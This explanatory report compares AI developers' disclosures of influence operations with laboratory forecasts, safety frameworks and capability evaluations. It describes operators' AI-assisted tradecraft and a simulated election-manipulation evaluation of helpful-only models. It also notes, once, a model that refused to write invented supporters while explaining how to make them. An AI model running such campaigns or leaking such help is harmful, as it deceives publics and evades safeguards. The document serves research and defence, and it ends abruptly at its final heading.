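# How Influence Operations Use AI Tools in Practice, and How Laboratory Threat Models Compare

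## Influence operations and the reports that disclose them

An influence operation is an organised effort to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. The people who run it, called operators, may pose as ordinary voters on social media, publish news sites with invented staff, forge government documents or persuade real newspapers to print articles by journalists who do not exist. None of this requires artificial intelligence. Ben Nimmo, who has long investigated such campaigns, describes a typical older case in a Carnegie Endowment handbook by Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022). In October 2019, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake American accounts, was feeding Instagram memes to supporters of Black Lives Matter and to supporters of gun rights at the same time.

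Since 2024, operators have used AI models in influence operations, and the companies that make the models have begun to catch them. A disclosure report is a published account of an operation that an AI developer, social media platform, government or independent investigator found or shut down. These reports are the main public evidence of tradecraft, the working methods operators actually use. Researchers write threat models, which state who might misuse AI, how, and with what effect. They also run laboratory demonstrations, which are experiments, simulations and evaluations that show what misuse could achieve. Report writers and researchers both want to know the uplift, or how much more an actor achieves with AI than without it. Their answers do not always match, and anyone deciding where to put defences needs to know where they differ.

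### Propaganda, marketing and fraud

Definitions of influence operations differ in detail, but all include concealment. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines them as deceptive attempts to shape opinion or politics "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses a looser definition, in which the actors "typically" conceal their origin, sponsorship or coordination. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* requires only that the effort rely on covert activity "in part or in whole".

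These definitions exclude open propaganda because the audience knows who is speaking. A government that praises itself on its own television channel is trying to change minds, but viewers can discount the message. Work for state media is hard to classify. Anthropic counted as an influence operation the work of four account holders who used Claude to write for Russian outlets such as Sputnik and RT. The ownership of those outlets is publicly known, but the operators passed Russian claims through a chain of other outlets, so the claims appeared to later readers to be independent reporting.

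Political marketing uses many of the same skills as influence operations, but its sponsors do not hide their involvement. In two of the nine influence cases that Anthropic described, an advertising or marketing firm ran the deception alongside its normal business. Investigators call selling influence operations to clients "influence-as-a-service."

Fraud differs from influence operations in its goal, which is money. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) puts scams under a separate heading and breaks them into three steps: a cold contact, a message that stirs strong emotion, and the extraction of payment. Scammers and influence operators still use many of the same methods. Both use personas, which are invented or stolen identities under which content appears, and inauthentic accounts, which are social media accounts that hide who runs them. Both also create false fronts,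 which are fake or misleading institutions, such as think tanks or news sites, that make an operation look credible. One scam in the OpenAI report used at least six fake law firms. The report also has a separate section on a set of accounts, probably Chinese, that drafted paid consulting offers to American officials. Those operators seemed to be seeking recruits rather than an audience.

### Who runs them

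State bodies run some influence operations themselves. OpenAI reported that a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked the model to polish status reports describing at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic traced three accounts to Iranian propaganda institutions, including one under the culture ministry. State media staff run other operations from their newsrooms, and Anthropic banned a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova. Among contractors, Anthropic named LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency whose fake news sites leaned left or right depending on who was paying. Political movements also run operations, including an Iranian opposition movement in exile. An operation can be as small as one person in Bangladesh's Gaibandha District, who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce invented news in favour of the Awami League, the party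 that lost power in the 2024 uprising.

It can be difficult to sort a case into one of these kinds because part of what a contractor sells is deniability for the client. Anthropic could not confirm who had commissioned LKM's output, and it found no proof that the Awami League directed or paid the operator in Gaibandha. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that an Iranian campaign OpenAI exposed in October 2026 looked like the work of a company for hire, but OpenAI did not name a company.

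### What operators use

ChatGPT and Claude are hosted models, which run on the developer's machines and which users reach through an app or a programming interface. The developer can see how they are used and ban accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where the developer can't see the use. An operation's choice between the two kinds greatly affects how easily it can be stopped. The Chinese status reports mentioned locally run copies of DeepSeek and Qwen, two families of Chinese open-weight models. When ChatGPT refused to help the same user plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister, the campaign apparently went ahead without it.

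Anthropic found influence operators using both pipelines and agents. A pipeline is a fixed chain of steps in which the output of one tool feeds the next. The operator in Gaibandha, for example, used one script to request headlines, stories and image descriptions from Claude in set batches, other software to turn them into audio and video, and a second script to queue the videos on YouTube. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to take several actions in a row, working out each step as it goes with little human direction. Some operators kept political doctrine and lists of banned words in files that their AI systems reused from one session to the next.

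Few operations rely on a single program. In multi-tool misuse, one operation combines text generation, translation, image tools, scripts and ordinary software. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to write social media posts, produce code to automate logins on several platforms, and format usernames and links for a worksheet. Operators also combine AI tools from different companies. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian-origin group, apparently a marketing company, that made its videos with other firms' AI tools. AI may also play only a small part in an operation. One Russian group used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting a supposed Israeli institute, whose website was largely plagiarized. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet.

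### Who discloses, and what each one sees

With the tools scattered in this way, no single observer has the whole operation in view.

An AI developer can see operators' prompts and drafts as they plan, choose targets and write, before they post. Anthropic says this often lets it act before an operation gets going. A developer can also see how an operation is run. Johnson reported that operators in a Russian campaign used ChatGPT for internal reports that covered wage scales and decisions on hiring and firing. The developer's view ends at publication, so Anthropic uses public sources, press reports and data from other companies to learn what happened to the content afterwards.

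Besides accounts and posts, a platform can see technical data that readers cannot. In August 2019 Twitter released data on 940 accounts that it tied to the Chinese government, and it could also report that some had connected from addresses inside mainland China, where the state blocks Twitter for nearly everyone. Independent investigators have only public material and whatever a platform chooses to share. Jacob Wallis, in Jackson and colleagues, describes how a team of three at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, analysed the 3.6 million tweets in that release. The accounts claimed to be in many different places but posted during Beijing office hours. Many had started as spam accounts, and some that had advertised Indonesian IT support switched together to posting in Chinese about the Hong Kong protests. For a second release in June 2020, the institute had nine days to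 analyse 23,750 accounts. Twitter withheld another 150,000, which the operators had stolen from real users, to protect those users' privacy.

Governments can use intelligence services and investigative powers to uncover activity that isn't visible on social media. In 2023, for example, the US Department of Justice accused Chinese police officers of harassing dissidents through fake accounts, and also of recruiting a security engineer from a Western communications company.

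The four share leads. A tip from Meta led OpenAI to a Russian-origin operation aimed at African readers, and a tip from investigators at All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to a Russian speaker who was running a radio station's political output in the Central African Republic.

### Reporting from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI began its series of threat reports in early 2024 with state-affiliated groups, and its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* links the reports in order. The first report to focus on influence operations came out in May 2024 and covered five, including two Russian operations and Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese one. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* noted that the operations were rather alike despite their geographical spread, using the models to write comments in several languages or to debug code. OpenAI published *An update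 on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* in October 2024, a year with many elections.

In 2025 the reports became regular and broader. OpenAI published reports in February, June and October that covered influence operations alongside scams and hacking. The June edition, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), described ten cases in all. Anthropic started a series in March 2025 with a report on a single influence-as-a-service network, and published again in August and November. In September 2026 it described nine influence operations with audiences on six continents.

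OpenAI meanwhile began to write about individual operations at greater length. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, covers two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, one of which blamed AI data centres for rising household electricity bills. The report on the supposed Israeli institute came out on 25 August. On 8 October OpenAI described a Russian-run think tank in Latin America and a set of invented journalists working for an Iranian campaign. Johnson called these two the first high-impact campaigns OpenAI had reported, with ratings of five and four on a six-step scale where most had scored one or two. That slightly overstates how new they were, since OpenAI had already placed two operations at the low end of four in February.

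### The Breakout Scale

The six steps come from the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo published with the Brookings Institution in 2020. Nimmo later led threat intelligence at Meta and then, according to the speaker notes for OpenAI's 2025 online event *Disrupting Malicious Uses of AI*, moved to OpenAI to investigate misuse. An investigator rates an operation by how many communities its content has reached and on how many platforms. A community is a group of like-minded people who share a source of news, such as a Facebook group or the readership of a local paper. Platforms include newspapers, broadcasters and the public statements of celebrities. Nimmo illustrates the steps with examples that all predate today's AI tools.

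| Category | How far the content has gone | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, one community | Twitter bots repeat a message, and only other bots in the network retweet it |
| Two | Several platforms but no new community, or several communities on one platform | The Russian operation Secondary Infektion posted forgeries on more than 300 sites, and real users mostly ignored them |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | In late 2020 Spamouflage's posts caught on with influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, Britain and Venezuela |
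| Four | Mainstream media report it uncritically | In 2017 the *Los Angeles Times* embedded two tweets by Russian trolls in a story about Starbucks |
| Five | A celebrity or politician amplifies it | Jeremy Corbyn, then Britain's opposition leader, unveiled trade documents that Secondary Infektion had planted online |
| Six | It causes, or credibly threatens, a direct effect on policy, diplomacy or events | Pakistan summoned the Swiss ambassador over an event staged by an operation known as Indian Chronicles |

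A newspaper can raise an operation to Category Four without endorsing its claim, because reporting the claim is enough to spread it to people who may not use social media. Category Five ranks higher because a candidate's remark prompts coverage in many outlets at once, and a pop star's remark reaches fans who may not follow the news.

Ratings fit individual moments better than whole campaigns. A Spamouflage video that Nimmo found from November 2020 was Category Two. It appeared on YouTube, on a Facebook page with no followers, and through a cluster of Twitter accounts. Another of the operation's videos reached Category Five when Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted it to 1.7 million followers. The categories are also broad. In 2026 OpenAI placed two operations in Category Three, though at opposite ends of it. Posts from one, the institute campaign, typically drew few views, while the other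 supplied content to a Russian network whose main Telegram channel had 1.4 million subscribers.

Nimmo meant the scale to help investigators decide what to do next. They can quietly watch a Category One or Two operation while they work out who is responsible. For Category Three, he advises telling the platforms first and holding off on telling the public, because press coverage could push the operation up to Category Four. Category Five or Six usually calls for immediate exposure.

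The scale measures how far an operation spreads. Nimmo describes it as a gauge of potential impact, because an operation cannot affect people who never see it. He says that finding an operation's actual effect on a country would take later analysis of much larger data sets. EU DisinfoLab, a research group, points out that "impact" might mean online reach, real-world outcomes, or shifts in attitudes and behaviour. A rating of Five is evidence of online reach, but little evidence of whether anybody changed their mind.

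*Towards A New Toolkit* argues that the scale suits campaigns that need to go viral but misrates those that do not. It proposes adding measures for one-to-one exchanges between people and AI and for how deeply fake personas are embedded in a community. In one of Anthropic's cases, operators cloned a real activist's account and used it to talk with the activist's contacts inside Iran. By Nimmo's two questions, these private conversations would rate a One, however much the contacts revealed.

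## What the reports can and cannot show

Investigators can rate only the operations they find, and they write up only some of those. Operations drop out at each of several steps between a suspicious account and a published report.

### How a case comes to light

A case starts with an alert or a tip. Of the nine influence cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report, seven came from the company's own detection and investigations and two from tips. A single request rarely reveals an influence operation. One banned user in Kenya had Claude write batches of exactly 50 tweets, many praising the energy minister, and used the same template, word for word, to advertise retail brands. OpenAI's October 2025 report described looking for patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges. An operator who only occasionally asks a model for a translation leaves hardly any pattern and probably goes unnoticed.

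Investigators then try to work out who is behind the account. Anthropic tied about 70 news sites to LKM, the French advertising agency, because LKM had registered the domains from France within ten weeks and hosted them in one place. Anthropic published its findings on the Kenyan case although it never identified the organisation responsible.

In the next step, matching, investigators search the public internet for text that the model produced. In one case from its February 2026 report, OpenAI searched for seven tweets that a user linked to the Russian network Rybar had generated from a single prompt. It found six of them, each on a different X account, but could not confirm how they got from the user to those accounts. Lightly edited articles are still easy to recognise, but heavily rewritten ones may not be, and a search of the public internet cannot find messages sent in private chats.

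The company then bans the accounts and can no longer observe the operation. OpenAI reported on the Russian-origin group it calls "Stop News" in October 2024, and a year later it was banning the group's accounts again. Anthropic expects the operator in Gaibandha, Bangladesh, to open new accounts too. Adding up the cases in successive reports would count some operations twice.

Finally, the company chooses which cases to publish. Anthropic says its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones from eight months of work. Routine operations, which may well be the majority, are the least likely to appear.

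### Taking the operators' word for it

Much of what a developer knows about an operation comes from the operators' own descriptions, and operators have reasons to exaggerate when they are reporting to a boss or selling to a client. In the Russian campaign in Latin America that OpenAI exposed in October 2026, the main use of ChatGPT was writing internal reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases OpenAI did not see its models producing the campaign's content, though a reader who sees "AI-enabled" in a headline could easily assume they did. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the campaign's fake research centre published seemed to be original work by local staff who did not know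 they were working for Russians.

Sellers of influence operations have the clearest motive to exaggerate their reach. Anthropic banned the account of a Turkish technology company that ran about a thousand fake X accounts aimed at Malaysian voters. The company's dashboard showed millions of views for a senior Malaysian official's account, but Anthropic could not verify the figure. OpenAI also had trouble judging the reach of a network that advertised its skill at finding influential voices online. The network's one sizeable X account had 17,000 followers, but the network may have acquired them by hijacking the account. It dated from 2014, had tweeted for three days and had then gone silent for almost a decade, a history typical of hijacked accounts.

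OpenAI found public evidence supporting some boasts in the status reports of the ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user claimed that operators had spread a false story that the dissident Jie Lijian was dead, using a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone. Voice of America's Chinese service had described such a rumour in October 2023, and OpenAI found an obituary posted that August by an X account calling itself Jie's funeral committee. The user also claimed that operators had set up accounts on the social network Bluesky in the names of leading dissidents. OpenAI found five accounts posing as one of them, Hui Bo, all opened on the same day in December 2024.

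Other activities the user claimed left no public trace, such as operators posing as US immigration officials to frighten a dissident. OpenAI concluded that it could not prove or disprove everything the user had said. The user's admissions of failure are easier to believe, such as the note that platforms had removed almost 200 of the accounts attacking Takaichi within days.

### Out of sight

Companies probably catch careless operators more often than careful ones. The Iranian users whom Anthropic banned hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were. Some of their documents carried their institution's branding in the footer. The operator in Gaibandha named a program "fake_news_3.py". Careful operators can be caught too, as Anthropic traced one operation to officials of the United Arab Emirates although its operator had tried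 to prevent this. But companies cannot write case studies about operators they never catch, so the published cases may make influence operations look sloppier than they are.

Developers cannot see what people do with open-weight models. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) argues that small models suit operators who care more about deniability than about having the best model. If so, the operators most determined to stay hidden are also the most likely to be missing from the reports.

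Developers also cannot directly observe what happens to content once it leaves their service. Anthropic matched some of Claude's output to material that Russian state outlets had published or broadcast, but could not tell what share of those outlets' work had passed through Claude. In the Emirati case, the operator wrote testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic refers in its list of trends to testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but says in its account of the case that it cannot confirm that any testimony reached its intended audience. The more cautious wording is safer to rely on.

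Low reach also has more than one possible explanation. Anthropic writes that it stopped LKM's network early, before it could build an audience. But the network's sites went up in mid-2025, and the report covers accounts that Anthropic disrupted from December onwards. The sites had months to find readers and mostly failed, which suggests a weak operation as much as a quick ban. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, points out that it is still unclear whether even the campaigns that do reach people change their opinions.

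Outsiders can check only part of what the reports claim. Indicators are traces that identify an operation, such as web domains and account names. Anthropic printed a sample of LKM's sites and offers the full list separately. It shares indicators from other cases with platforms and research partners. OpenAI's reports rely heavily on screenshots of posts. Meta publicly posted a file of indicators from its 2023 action against Spamouflage. An outsider with a list of domains can confirm that the sites exist and resemble one another, but only the developer has the prompts, so the outsider has to trust the developer's claim that the text came from its model.

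### Ten cases, many possible totals

The number of disclosed cases does not show, even roughly, how many operations use AI. Estimating that number would require knowing what share of operators use hosted models and what share of those the companies catch. A developer cannot measure either share because it can't see the operators who use other models or the ones it fails to detect.

If companies have disclosed ten operations and publish every one they catch, the total number of operations is 10 ÷ (*h* × *c*), where *h* is the share of operations that use hosted models and *c* is the share of those that the companies catch. The shares below are invented for illustration.

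| Share of operators using hosted models | Companies catch 50% of them | Companies catch 25% | Companies catch 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25 operations in all | 50 | 250 |
| 40% | 50 | 100 | 500 |
| 20% | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |

Ten published cases could come from a total of 25 operations or 1,000, depending on what share the companies detect. If the companies publish only half of what they detect, the total doubles in either case.

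A government that knew the total number of operations still would not know where to spend its money. The table shows two cases in which the total is 100 and companies catch ten. If 40 operations use hosted models, better detection could find 30 more. If 20 do, it could find only ten more, because the other 80 run on machines that no developer can see. Trends are also hard to interpret, because twenty cases next year could mean twice as many operations, better detection, or a company more willing to publish.

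To estimate how many fish live in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them and put them back. Later they catch a second batch and count the marked ones. The fewer marked fish they find, the larger the estimated population. The estimate is the size of the first catch times the size of the second, divided by the number of marked fish in the second. Two companies' reports resemble two catches. If each company discloses ten operations and five appear on both lists, the formula gives 10 × 10 ÷ 5, or 20 operations.

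The formula works only if the two companies find operations independently, but AI companies share tips. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI warned it about a repeat offender on OpenAI's service. If four of the five shared cases came from tips like that, the second company found six operations by itself, one of which was on the first company's list, and the estimate becomes 10 × 6 ÷ 1, or 60. That estimate isn't reliable either, because the second company might have found some of those four without a tip.

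Other distortions push the estimated total in different directions. Both companies tend to catch careless operators, which makes the total look too small. Operators who use only one company's model can't appear on the other's list, which makes it look too large. The estimate also leaves out operators who use only open-weight models, since neither company can detect them through its own service.

### When the publisher has a stake

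One of the two probably Chinese campaigns in OpenAI's report of 10 June 2026 criticised the building of data centres in the United States, and OpenAI has been trying to raise money to build such centres.

OpenAI named that campaign "Data Center Bandwagon". The people behind it probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and posed online as Americans. According to OpenAI, they asked for comic strips about a power grid operator's capacity auction, where the grid operator buys commitments to supply power at peak demand. They based the comics on a real regional newspaper's reporting and used them to argue that ordinary households were paying for AI's electricity. Accounts on X posted the comics alongside links to genuine news stories.

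The same team targeted Chinese critics abroad, though ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on the dissident Li Ying. They also posed as Chinese immigrants in America, including students, mothers and clerks, and drafted messages to a YouTuber to get a former Chinese police officer in the United States to talk about American failings. OpenAI thought this tactic was new.

The other campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons that attacked US tariffs as a bid for technological dominance. The prompts specified that the cartoons should show President Trump and leave out Xi Jinping. OpenAI also linked this group to X accounts that had claimed, from late 2025, that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data, a claim OpenAI says was entirely false. The evidence for the link is weaker than a text match, since none of the accounts making the claim appeared to have posted anything written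 by ChatGPT. But they had repeatedly amplified the campaign's posts, and accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated tweet within a few hours.

Neither campaign spread far. OpenAI put "Tech and Tariffs" in Category One of the Breakout Scale and found no meaningful spread of "Data Center Bandwagon" beyond the campaign's own activity.

The report appeared five days after Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) covered accusations of this kind from the AI industry. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* recounts that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum had blamed "foreign-sourced dark money" for local opposition. Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a giant data centre in Utah, had accused a local nonprofit and a consultancy of working for the Chinese government. Both organisations denied it, and the nonprofit's tax filings showed revenue of about $200,000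 in 2024, in line with the previous decade. TechSpot remarked that public opinion hardly needed swaying, and a recent Gallup poll had found that 71% of Americans opposed data centres in their communities.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI: 'Likely' Chinese influence operation* noted that OpenAI was not a neutral party, since it planned to build data centres, but that it had not claimed foreign propaganda was driving the opposition. Ben Nimmo, who wrote OpenAI's report, told reporters that "the debate existed already" and that he had seen no sign that the Chinese operation had influenced it. Darren Linvill, who co-leads a centre at Clemson University that tracks foreign influence campaigns, told NPR that his team also "haven't found much". He could not rule out quiet payments to influencers, but thought China had little need to make them.

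OpenAI's stake probably affected which campaigns it wrote about more than what it found. If it had wanted to blame China for the backlash, it would not have stressed how little the campaigns achieved. But it might not have given half a report to a Category One campaign on another subject, and it presented this one as part of a contest over "democratic AI". Some news coverage also left out OpenAI's caveats. Bloomberg's headline, *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026), went further than OpenAI's findings. Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026), in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, expected the findings to strengthen claims by Republicans and AI's supporters that foreigners were meddling in the debate.

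### What one good case can settle

Despite these gaps, a single well-documented case is enough to prove that a practice exists. Anthropic's report, for example, shows that someone has used an AI model to impersonate a real activist in live conversations, however many operations there are in total.

The reports are also the best source on how the work gets done. A listener to Radio Lengo Songo in the Central African Republic could perhaps have guessed at the station's Russian sympathies, but could not have known that a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to draft staff contracts demanding loyalty to the president and to Russia, or to score employees' articles and recommend whom to fire. That kind of detail is recorded almost nowhere except in a developer's logs. Outside researchers can sometimes study the effects of AI without the logs. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues,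 2025), for example, examines those effects at a Russia-linked propaganda site that had adopted generative AI.

A practice's absence from the reports is much weaker evidence than its presence. In August 2025, *AI Propaganda factories with language models* stated that no confirmed state actor had yet run a significant operation on hosted models. By September 2026, Anthropic had linked Claude accounts to three Iranian state institutions and to officials of the United Arab Emirates.

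## What laboratories and researchers predicted

Researchers published forecasts of AI-assisted propaganda about three years before AI developers began to disclose real cases. Developers have since written the risk into their safety rules, though one removed it and later restored part of it. Some also test models for the abilities an influence operation would need.

### Forecasts from 2021 and 2023

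In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model that could write fluent text from a short prompt. A team led by Ben Buchanan at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied how propagandists might use it and published *Truth, Lies, and Automation* in May 2021. For comparison, the team used the Russian effort to interfere in the 2016 American presidential election, which had relied on hundreds of people.

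Georgetown University's *Can AI Write Disinformation?* describes tests of GPT-3 on the kinds of writing used in disinformation campaigns, from tweets denying climate change to messages meant to change Americans' minds about sanctions on China. The researchers concluded that the model could take over much of the writing and might help a campaign reach more people, but they did not think it could run one. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quoted their judgement that no existing system could replace "the entirety of the IRA", the Internet Research Agency. The researchers worried more about experienced operators using a model to try many versions of a message and see which caught on.

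*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) looked further ahead. Its six authors, from CSET, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory, drew on a workshop they had held in October 2021 and called their forecast inherently speculative. The forecast goes further than the 2021 paper on who would take part in influence operations and on personal contact with targets.

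| Subject | 2021 forecast | 2023 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Staff spend much less time writing | Text gets cheaper, and so do costly tactics such as testing messages on several platforms |
| Scale | The same staff produce far more messages | Campaigns grow more easily once a model writes the text |
| New actors | Governments such as China's and Russia's could readily use such a model | More propagandists, of more kinds, with firms for hire gaining an edge |
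| Personalisation | Messages aimed at particular groups | Chatbots that talk to one target at a time |
| Detection | Machine text blends in, so defenders should look for fake accounts | Fewer copied posts, which had given away many earlier campaigns |

Most of these predictions depend on writing being a large part of an influence operation's cost. If it is, cheap text makes operations possible for people who could not have afforded a staff of writers, and it most helps those who do not know their audience's language. It also lets an operator word every post differently, where an overworked writer might have pasted the same post into fifty accounts. But if the main expense is maintaining fake accounts and finding readers, cheaper writing changes much less. The CSET team's advice to look for fake accounts suggests that they saw this too.

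Renée DiResta, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, had already warned that operators might use synthetic text in bulk "to stitch a blanket of pervasive lies", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Assessing the risks of language model deepfakes to democracy*. The danger she described comes from the number of messages, even if no single one persuades anybody.

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) lists as an open question when propagandists without technical skill would get easy-to-use tools, since running a language model still took know-how and infrastructure. This part of the forecast quickly became outdated, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT about six weeks before the paper came out.

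### Persuasion in the developers' frameworks

AI developers publish safety frameworks that name the dangerous abilities they look for in a model and the precautions they will take if they find one. In the first, trial version of its framework, OpenAI tracked four categories, each graded from low to critical: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), came out on 15 April 2025. It tracked three categories and dropped persuasion.

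OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems needed solutions across society, such as standards for showing where content came from. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, instead of tracking persuasion, OpenAI would rely on its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, on limits to the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and on its investigations into misuse, which produce its disclosure reports. Since April 2025, OpenAI has therefore relied on catching operators for much of what it once relied on model testing to do.

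The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found OpenAI's reasoning for the change unpersuasive in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Shyam Krishna, who leads AI policy research at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. OpenAI's position has some merit, because a test before release cannot show whether an operator has working accounts or an audience, and monitoring sometimes can. But monitoring covers only hosted models, and OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025.

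OpenAI then brought the category back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with California's new law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, with influence operations and election interference as examples. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for the other three risks (cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control) but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

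Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. It added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under the current wording in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes settings over the course of interactions with it, so that severe harm becomes more likely than it would be without generative AI.

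That wording describes persuasion in conversation. A model that wrote a million comments for fake accounts would not reach the threshold unless the people interacting with it changed their minds. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and argues against very costly security for such models because it expects that the harm would come slowly and society could defend itself.

In a compliance framework it wrote for the same laws, Anthropic set its thresholds by how much of the work a model can do. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. It reaches Tier 2 if it can run a deceptive operation from start to finish, choosing its targets systematically, with less than 10% human oversight. For Tier 2, it must also be able to build relationships, exploit trust, and change a person's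 beliefs over a long period without the person noticing.

### A simulated campaign

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks published with it in September, describes a test of whether a model could reach those tiers. The model acts as an agent on simulated social media platforms, where it has to run a campaign lasting several weeks. It has tools to create or acquire accounts, publish posts and track how they perform. The simulation bans accounts and limits how often they can post, so the model has to adapt.

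Anthropic uses two scenarios. In one, the model must discourage a candidate's supporters from voting by faking a grassroots movement. In the other, it must find divisions between groups in a country and inflame them with emotional messages written for each group. The model attempts each scenario eight times at each of three levels of difficulty, which differ in the number of personas and platforms and the length of the campaign. Anthropic publishes the median score out of 32 at the hardest level. It tests "helpful-only" versions, which have had less training to refuse harmful requests, to find out what the model can do.

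| Helpful-only model | Discouraging voters | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

Mythos 5.1's scores fell in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but the company called the result inconclusive for two reasons. The model scored so close to the maximum that the test could no longer distinguish between models near the threshold. Claude also simulated the people Mythos 5.1 was trying to influence, so it is unclear whether real people would have trusted the model or kept their new beliefs.

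Models that received different verdicts can also have similar scores. Anthropic had judged the helpful-only Opus 5 to be "well below" what an autonomous operation needs, but it scored only 2.5 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on the scenario about inflaming divisions. Mowshowitz (2026) noted that November, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, that Anthropic's card for a later model, Mythos 5.2, also covers influence campaigns.

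The versions of these models with full safety training refused both scenarios. Anthropic measures refusal separately, and Mythos 5.1 did worse as the tasks got longer. It declined 99.67% of single harmful requests about elections. In longer conversations where the user kept pressing, it responded appropriately 90% of the time. In one of them, it kept refusing to write a list of invented supporters while describing how someone could make one. Given control of a computer, it refused about 86% of 112 harmful tasks, some of which involved producing and spreading harmful content. The three tests use different requests, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Anthropic ran them without the extra safeguards in its products.

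All of these refusal tests use requests that are openly harmful from the start or become so, but operators often make requests that look ordinary. The Kenyan user whom Anthropic banned had one template for both political tweets and retail advertising, and the advertising requests alone would have given a model no reason to refuse.

The models in these tests are also stronger than the ones most operators use. Nearly all the misuse that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 ran on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one case involved the more capable class that includes Mythos.

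### What laboratory demonstrations leave out

Anthropic's simulation is one of four types of laboratory demonstration, and each type omits a different part of a real operation.

In a reader experiment, researchers show people a text written by a model, often alongside one by a human, and then ask what they believe. CSET's work on sanctions against China included such a test. These experiments measure how much a message influences someone who has just read it, but not whether it would reach readers in practice. Researchers give participants the message, whereas an operator has to get it past a platform's enforcement and in front of people who could scroll on. The researchers may also have selected the model's best attempts, which a careful operator would do but a hurried one might not.

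Conversation experiments replace the text with a chatbot. In one published in March, Google DeepMind (2026) randomly assigned participants to a condition with no AI, a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or a model that steered them without explicit instructions. The researchers measured participants' attitudes before and after, then gave them a chance to act on those attitudes. They studied both how often the model succeeded and how often it tried to manipulate people at all. Because participants had agreed to take part before the first message, the experiment doesn't test how an operator would approach a target. An operator has to find the right person, give them a reason to answer a stranger, and keep a false identity believable for weeks.

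Simulations of AI-run accounts, such as Anthropic's, measure whether models can plan a campaign, maintain many personas and recover from setbacks. They leave out the human audience, and the researchers decide how strict the enforcement is. A real platform can compare an account with millions of others and change its rules quickly. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can organise a campaign, but not that its accounts would avoid removal.

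Researchers also test models in combination, for example by passing a script from a text model to a voice model and an image model. These tests measure whether the chain works, how much a person has to fix, and whether the models together can do something that one of them would refuse to do alone. The tests usually end with a finished file and leave out publication, whereas the operator in Gaibandha still had to get videos onto YouTube and find viewers.

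Developers have found operators using AI to write status reports, staff contracts and wage scales. None of the four types of experiment covers management, so none would have predicted this.

### Six predictions to check

The forecasts, frameworks and tests imply the following predictions about operations that use AI. Disclosure reports could contradict each of them.

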